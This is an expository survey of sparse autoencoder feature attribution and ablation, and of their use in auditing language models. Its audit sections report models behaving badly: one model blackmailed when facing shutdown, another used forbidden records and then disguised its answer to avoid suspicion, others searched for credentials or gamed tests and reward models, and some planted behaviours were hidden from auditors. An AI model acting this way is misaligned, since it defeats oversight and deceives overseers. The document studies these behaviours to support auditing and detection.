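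Reading the same text with several dictionary sizes needs no new method. A smaller dictionary may have an intact general feature where a larger one has gaps, and the larger one may have features the smaller one lacks, such as one for "make sure". The reader then has to reconcile several lists, and any concept too rare for the largest dictionary is still missing.

Comparing several training runs helps identify features that depend on chance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from different runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, agreement between runs doesn't rule out absorption, because the same loss rewards the same shortcut each time, so a feature can have the same gap in every run.

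Reporting the reconstruction error for each token takes almost no extra work, since anyone who computes a profile already has the activation and the features. Readers can use the error to spot incomplete profiles, but not to detect absorption or splitting, which can occur even when reconstruction is perfect. A profile can also miss a concept when the error is low. If the features miss 10 percent of an activation's squared length, a concept that accounts for 2 percent could be absent from the profile.

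When a conclusion depends on a concept being absent, the best check is to look for the concept in the activation itself. The linear probes in the spelling experiments detected first letters that the matching SAE features missed, and on average no SAE feature did as well as the probes. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can test for a concept the reader already has in mind but can't reveal new ones. Even a successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may not be using.

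## Active features and features the model uses

Like a successful probe, an active feature may reflect information that the model doesn't use, or that it uses for something other than the output a reader wants to explain. To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to choose an output and find out how the feature affects it. Researchers usually choose the model's score for one possible next token, before the model converts its scores into probabilities.

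### Attribution and ablation

The direct test is ablation. The researcher sets one feature's strength to zero at one token, runs the rest of the model again and measures how much the output falls:

ablation effect = F(x) − F(x − f_i d_i)

Here F(x) is the output as a function of the activation x. Subtracting f_i d_i removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Every entry in a profile needs its own run, so a text with 100,000 entries needs 100,000 runs.

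Attribution is a faster estimate of the same effect. It multiplies the feature's strength by the gradient of the output along the feature's direction, which is the rate at which the output rises as the feature gets stronger:

attribution = f_i × (d_i · ∇F(x))

A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient ∇F(x), and with it the attributions of all the features at that layer.

In the invented "Java" profile, the next token in the sentence is "in". Suppose the gradients for its score are as follows:

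| Feature | Strength | Gradient for "in" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Proper noun | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Indonesian places | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Relocation | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Programming languages | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The relocation feature contributes the most to the score for "in" by a wide margin, although it ranks only fourth by strength and no higher than third when weighted by rarity. The proper noun feature ranks second by strength but contributes nothing. This ranking by contribution holds only for "in". If the output were the score for "Jakarta" later in the text, the feature for Indonesian places might contribute the most.

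Attribution and ablation disagree when the output doesn't change linearly with a feature's strength. Suppose the score for "in" rises with the relocation feature only up to a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, yet removing the feature would lower the score. Attention can cause this error because a token that already receives nearly all the attention can gain little more.

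*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested how far the straight-line estimate holds in four language models by adding feature directions to activations in growing amounts. When the amount matched a feature's maximum observed strength, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that amount, the predicted size of the effect was badly wrong for most features.

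### Two worked prompts

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they were active and by how much they affected the model's output, and compared the two rankings on two unfinished sentences. They used an SAE with about a million features at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the first sentence, John says he wants to be alone right now, and the model has to complete "John feels". They measured each feature's effect on the score for "sad" minus the score for "happy".

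Attribution and ablation ranked the same two features highest, one for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The top features by average strength were several that fire on the marker at the start of the text. With those removed, the top feature was the same as by attribution, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Both are accurate, but they reveal little about how the model gets to "sad".

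The second sentence was "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the output was the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. By strength, the Lakers feature ranked 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd, so anyone who read only the 50 strongest entries would have missed all three.

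Three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across both sentences, ablation effects correlated with attribution at 0.81 and with strength at 0.12.

Templeton and colleagues also changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This is good evidence that the effects depend on the question rather than just the topic.

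"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes the Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked. When "Sacramento" was compared with other alternatives, the top features were sometimes about trivia or geography in general. On some other prompts, the top features mostly described the input or the output, possibly because the intermediate steps happened at other layers. The two example sentences show that how strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, but not how often a profile contains the steps behind an answer.

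### Removing the top features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, made a larger comparison with a method they call Gradient SAE. It multiplies each feature's strength by the gradient for the model's answer and averages the result over the input tokens. They took questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly, removed the top features from every token, and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

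| Features removed | Chosen by average strength | Chosen by Gradient SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half the number active on the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing features from the bottom of either ranking left at least 98 percent of answers correct, so many active features hardly matter for these answers. The ranking by average strength uses no information about the answer, so it was bound to do worse, but the gap is strikingly large.

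If the model answers wrongly after features are removed, those features may have encoded the answer or merely kept the model working normally. In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage. At best, the model gave the other question's answer 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent when they chose features by strength. Removing features makes an answer wrong much more reliably than inserting them produces a particular answer.

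Features that correlate with a behaviour can also have little effect on it. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 percent. Guo and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they were statistically associated with the answer. Removing the first-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3 percent, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much as removing the first.

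They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern held across their four models. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and linear probes did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probes did worse partly because they read only the last token, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

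Guo and colleagues also prove that correlations can't, in general, establish whether a model uses a feature. Two models can give identical outputs on every prompt in a collection and still respond differently when an activation is moved in a direction in which it never varied across those prompts. Comparing two collections of texts can therefore identify features to test by ablation, but the comparison alone doesn't establish what those features do.

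How often a feature fires may be somewhat more informative. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that in three of four SAE designs, rarer features were more likely to count as causal, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. This gives some support to weighting profiles by rarity. TopK SAEs showed the opposite, with a correlation of 0.74, but the more frequent features in TopK SAEs also tend to be stronger, which raises those features' attributions.

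### Attribution graphs

Attribution can also estimate how features affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the model gets from one prompt to one output token. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

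The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the reconstruction errors. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, which makes these direct effects linear. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its raw encoder output.

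An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder didn't reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that something unexplained affected the output but not where it came from. One request to write malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

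Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and loses 20 percent of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers therefore group related features by hand into supernodes. For example, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features support the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one.

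This grouping assumes that the differences between the features don't matter for this prompt and that their effects point the same way. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same three features might need to stay separate. Choosing the groups also lets the researcher tell a tidier story than the graph supports. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method good enough for all their cases, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

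Later work has automated more of this step. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that have similar causes and similar effects, and penalises groups whose members have opposite effects. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the task to a language model, though its method ignores the features' layers, positions and connections. The method still found groups of river features on a prompt that didn't mention water. Gemma 2 2B continued the prompt with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that the features reflected what the model was about to write.

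A graph is a hypothesis about the model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs by suppressing features in the original model. In the acronym example, suppressing the group of features for "Digital" or the one for "Analytics" weakened the group that prepares the letters "DA", as the graph predicted. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The predictions were much less accurate for layers far after the change.

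Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active on the text after that letter. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention.

Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for well-known people suppress. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the features for being unable to answer are off. They are on for an invented name such as "Michael Batkin". A profile of the features active on the Jordan question omits them, so the researchers had to compare the two prompts to find their role.

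In graphs built from TopK SAEs, the set of active features is unstable. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features in small Pythia models and found that the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Suppose the lowest-scoring active feature has a score of 1.00 and the highest-scoring inactive one has 0.99. A tiny change can swap them, so that the first feature's strength drops from about 1 to zero and the second's rises from zero to about 1. A standard graph misses such swaps because it keeps the original set of active features.

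Li's corrected graph recomputes the list of active features. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error in predicted strengths from 74 to 12 percent of the true change. But when Li put the predicted strengths back into the model, the corrected graph predicted the effect on subject-verb agreement less accurately than the standard graph. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the real model, changes in the reconstruction error cancel much of the effect of features joining or leaving the list. A feature that appears or disappears after an ablation may therefore reflect the SAE's cutoff more than a change in what the model is doing.

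### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two transcoder features, A and B, that looked alike on the evidence usually used to label features but had different effects on the model's answers. Both were active on the same token when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. The examples that activated them most strongly were similar, mostly code that mentioned green, and both features promoted words for green. Suppressing B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing A had no effect.

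The features that A and B act on explain the difference. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that A would affect answers about hex codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

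To find such connections, they multiply the weight between two features by the first feature's average strength on tokens where the second is active. Tokens where the second feature is stronger count more in this average. Large weights between features that are almost never active together therefore matter less.

Knowing a feature's downstream features and promoted tokens helps only modestly in identifying which feature the model uses. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer when suppressed, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 from the strongest examples alone, 0.381 with the downstream features added, and 0.355 with the promoted tokens as well.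 Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

Features with similar labels can differ in more serious ways. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one connected to features for acting on it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test where it faced shutdown.

### Describing features by their effects

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe features from the model's weights, without example texts. They compare a feature's detector with the vectors for input tokens, and its direction with the vectors for output tokens and the directions the next attention layer responds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly detect input tokens, while many in late layers predict output tokens. The same kind of label should therefore suggest different uses in early and late layers.

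Some features mainly affect where the next layer attends. When Liu and Deng removed one of these, the relevant attention typically changed at least nine times as much as when they removed a feature of similar size at the same token. Such a feature may look meaningless in a profile because it matches no word or topic, yet still determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activates it most, so a feature that is only weakly active in an ordinary profile could have much less effect.

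An older way to describe effects is to strengthen a feature and see which output tokens become more likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that leaving out features whose effects didn't match their expected tokens made steering more successful. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to describe what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then test both descriptions. Among 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which both passed, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent.

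Most of these pairs were related. For example, one feature responds to "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In 7 percent of cases the two had no clear connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The 70.7 percent figure probably exaggerates how often an ordinary label would mislead, since it includes a feature that responds to game mechanics and promotes "balance" and "nerf". But a profile that lists only what activates each feature leaves out much of what they do.

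### What one ablation can show

An ablation on one input shows how much an output changes when a feature's contribution is removed at a given layer. A much larger change than the one from removing another feature of similar size is good evidence that the feature matters for that output on that input. But this doesn't confirm the feature's label. Removing the feature for "short" disrupted the spelling task only because that feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with "s".

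A small effect is harder to interpret because another feature may support the same prediction. Suppose either of two features on "Java" is enough for the model to predict "in". Removing either one alone leaves the score for "in" unchanged, but removing both lowers it. Ablating features in groups can reveal this if the researcher puts both features in the same group.

Later parts of the model can also compensate when an earlier part is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured this by ablating whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

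*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead proposes that a later component was already counteracting the one the researcher removed. Removing the first component also removes that opposition, so this explanation doesn't require any self-repair. Under either explanation, the ablation understates the component's direct contribution. The result also depends on whether the removed value is replaced with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, because these change the activation by different amounts.

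Testing a feature on one input also doesn't show what it does on others. A researcher who tried only the question about grass might have concluded that the model doesn't use feature A. A stronger test adds a second prompt on which the proposed explanation predicts a different result. The hex question was such a prompt for feature A, and the question about Bryant's rivals was one for the California feature.

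## How well profiles work in audits of language models

A model may behave badly in some unknown way, and an auditor often has to find out how without the kind of initial guess that a researcher usually has when ablating a feature. A profile is useful to the auditor if it points to something they would otherwise have missed, so the natural comparison is with what the same auditor learns by chatting with the model.

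### Models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

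The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it listed up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if a judge model matched any of them to the planted one. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

The SAE tool gives the agent a filtered set of profiles. It runs the model on 50 fixed prompts, such as "What are you optimizing for that users don't know about?", and encodes the activations at layer 50 with an SAE from Goodfire. At each token it keeps the 50 strongest features. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes features whose labels describe syntax or other low-level patterns. It also scores how well the remaining features at each token share a theme, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tool discards tokens that score below 0.4.

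This tool provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. The table shows the agent's overall success with chat alone and with some of the other tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words are given, with a helper model | 51.6% |
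| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that use activations helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the less effective training against confession. With five such tools, including the SAE, the agent succeeded on these models 46.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 percent with chat alone. On models with the more effective training, the same tools slightly lowered the agent's average success.

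The SAE tool's best case was one of the models that opposed AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The SAE tool raised that to 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws. Two of the tools with a helper model succeeded in 15 runs each. The model that opposed regulation was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so it isn't an independent test of the settings they chose.

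In another case, the features were relevant but the agent didn't use them well. One model wrote programs that gave the right output only on known test cases. Its profiles included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with tools that use no activations, so the low success rates are partly due to this agent's difficulty turning evidence into hypotheses.

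### What the coherence filter may hide

The filter is there because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent. But an auditor is looking for something unusual, and an unusual feature may not fit with the features around it. Suppose the only clue is a feature for Russian foreign policy, active on a token where the other features concern polite conversation. The features at that position share no theme apart from conversation, so the filter would probably discard them all, including the clue.

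The instructions for the coherence score also tell the judge to reject features about a model's identity, capabilities or style of communication. Such features would be active on almost any chatbot given these prompts, so they look like noise. But several of the planted behaviours are styles of communication, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and becoming more cheerful as a conversation continues. Rejecting these features could remove the most direct evidence of those behaviours.

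Unlabelled features also disappear, including any left unlabelled because they concern harmful content. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this was why many features in Goodfire's SAE had no labels.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose a coherence threshold of 0.4 by testing values from 0 to 1 on their 12 development models. For each value, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether the remaining features gave strong evidence for it. Lower thresholds left too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions. This comparison supports 0.4 over other thresholds, but it doesn't test whether coherence is the right thing to filter on.

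Comparing each model's profiles with the original Llama's on the same prompts would also remove features common to all chatbots, but it would keep a feature about communication style if the planted behaviour had strengthened it. The agent also couldn't run the SAE on its own prompts, so AuditBench tested one fixed set of profiles rather than everything an auditor could do with them.

### Choosing transcripts to read

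Feature strengths may be more useful for deciding which transcripts to read, because the reader can then check the transcript itself. Anthropic used them this way when assessing its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline identified features for concepts including deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes an assistant's behaviour, and used the strengths of these features to flag some for closer reading. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, reports that the SAE took its input from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

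Flagging transcripts for people to read can tolerate imprecise labels. If a feature for deception also responds to crime fiction, someone wastes a few minutes reading a harmless transcript. Missing a transcript is worse because nobody reads it, and features often stay inactive when their concept is present, as the measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet showed. The pipeline can also flag only the concepts on its list, as with the features Anthropic found through contrastive prompts for Claude Opus 4.6.

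In the card itself, Anthropic also describes following features through individual transcripts. In one, an earlier version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. One of its search queries was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to look less suspicious.

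Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval. The model's written reasoning supports this interpretation, since the model wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when the model wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the access was accidental. That conclusion is weaker because it depends on features being absent.

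Steering gave a more independent check in a transcript where the model searched for login credentials. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the search, but by making the model refuse more often. The feature affects this behaviour, but its strength doesn't simply measure how likely the model is to misbehave.

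Anthropic had less success using features to explain what post-training changed. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions became more common during post-training, but researchers found no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its strength. The effects of individual features often changed too. Searching the training data for key phrases was more informative here than the features, and explained some of the new behaviour.

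### Turning an activation directly into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that gives the auditor a written description instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which one model translates an activation into words and the other translates the words back into an activation. Each pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and both models start as copies of the model under study.

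The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and estimates the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns from this error by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

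The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To start with readable text, the researchers first trained both models on Claude's summaries of text passages, paired with the activations at the end of those passages. They also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

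### NLAs compared with labelled profiles

After training, the NLA descriptions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations. SAEs for small models often explain 75 to 90 percent, though these figures come from different models and layers. The SAE figures depend on the features' strengths and directions, which a person reading labels doesn't have. The NLA figure measures how much of the activation can be recovered from the text alone, and no comparable figure exists for a list of labels.

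A description can also state how concepts are related. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the NLA text suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". A profile might list a feature for rabbits, but the reader would have to work out that the model planned to use the word.

The main disadvantage of NLAs is that they invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. False claims were common, and further training didn't reduce them.

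The verbalizer is a full language model and could add inferences that the activation doesn't support, and a reader can't trace a phrase in its description back to a particular part of the activation. Feature labels can also be wrong, but a feature's strength comes from a fixed calculation, and a reader can look up the texts that activate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions generally agreed well with the active SAE features, but they could measure this only roughly because the descriptions are often more specific than the features.

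NLAs also need much more computation. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token text means generating half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE needs only a small calculation per token, and a turn-averaged SAE gives a short list for a whole message. SAEs are therefore better for monitoring many transcripts, while NLAs are better for reading a few closely.

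To test a claim in a description, a researcher can edit the text and use the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two activations is a direction for steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout one description and added the resulting direction to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in many of its completions, though steering worked only about half the time. The result shows that the described plan has some influence on the output, much as ablating a feature can show that the feature does.

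The strongest checks used evidence from outside the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, so researchers suspected faulty training examples. They then found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

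In another transcript, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this hypothesis, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. Here the NLA was more convenient for producing the hypothesis, and the features were used to check it.

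### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave both tools to an auditing agent. The agent had to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The agent succeeded if it found the motive behind this behavior.

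*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that agents without access to the model's training data found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE features pointed to individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea of exploiting reward models.

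The comparison somewhat favours the NLA. Both tools were trained on general text, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so it may already have contained information from the invented documents. Its descriptions could draw on that information as well as on the activation, which would still help an auditor but would make the descriptions weaker evidence of what the activation contained. In earlier work, agents did succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own training data.

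The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not reward models. Even with the better layer, the agent failed in most runs, so although the NLA did better than SAEs in this test, the result doesn't show that it can dependably find hidden motives.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions showed such signs 26 percent of the time on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

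Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested made signs of this belief more common, and steering away from it made them rarer. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic also tended to reduce the signs, though some differences were too small to be reliable. The measure can therefore help compare tests, but it doesn't show how often the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic plans to include these checks in future pre-release audits.

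### Describing several features together

One could also keep the SAE and have a language model describe its features in combination. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng et al., August 2026) did this with pairs of features. The model described features for coffee and for fragrant scents as "coffee and its aroma". But it described features for firmware security and for version numbers as "software version numbers", which leaves out security.

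A pair is much simpler than a profile, which can contain a hundred features at very different strengths. If the method worked on whole profiles, an auditor could remove one feature and see which part of the description changed. An auditor can't do this with NLAs, because their input isn't divided into features.

Meng and colleagues also give a reason for caution about tools that show only labels. They inspected 200 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45, or 11.5 percent of the full sample, had accurate labels. The share could differ in an actual profile, since some features are active far more often than others. Still, an agent that can't look at the examples has no way to tell which labels to ignore.

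### Explaining a single decision

Profiles work better when a system makes its decisions from the features themselves. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a system to tell human writing from AI writing. Their detector takes features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and records the maximum strength of each feature in a document. It keeps only features whose labels predict their strength on new documents with a rank correlation above 0.7. A simple classifier then adds up the strengths, each multiplied by a learned weight:

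score = b + Σ w_i h_i

Here h_i is the pooled strength of feature i, w_i is its weight and b is a constant. A feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.8 to the score for AI writing. The list of largest contributions therefore describes exactly how the classifier reached its decision, although the labels may not describe those features correctly.

The readable detector also performed well on unfamiliar text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of AI texts a detector finds with the share of its flagged texts that are AI-written.

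| Detector | Data like the training data | First new collection | Second new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and style counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma trained directly as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features with reliable labels | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

For the last row, Dugan and colleagues adapted the SAEs to the detection texts but left Gemma unchanged. When they instead used features from the version of Gemma trained as a detector, the score on the first new collection was only 75.4, which suggests that a readable classifier can have the same weaknesses as the model that supplies its features.

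One test of the explanations used a language model to rewrite documents, removing one labelled property at a time. If the labels are right, removing the properties with the largest contributions should change the score most. For academic peer reviews, contributions and measured changes had rank correlations of about 0.8 when the detector used only features with reliable labels. For a broad mixture of texts, the correlations were between 0.41 and 0.62, so the explanations are less reliable there.

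In another test, a language model rewrote AI documents to look human. Giving it a list of the detector's active features worked much better than giving it generic instructions. After three rounds of rewriting with updated lists, 60 to 100 percent of the documents passed as human. The lists evidently captured much of what the detector relied on, but they would also help anyone trying to evade it.

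Some of the evidence in the profiles was questionable. In the peer reviews, a feature for double colons after bold headings was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Another was active on opening square brackets in 22,541 reviews by Llama and 7 by people. Such habits may identify these models under these prompts but fail with other models or prompts. With a profile, a person accused of using AI could at least see that the decision depended on a formatting habit and object, which an ordinary neural detector wouldn't allow.

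A label can score highly and still be too broad, like "stop" for the feature active on "don't stop" and "can't stop". In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found this kind of problem to some degree in about half the features they examined.
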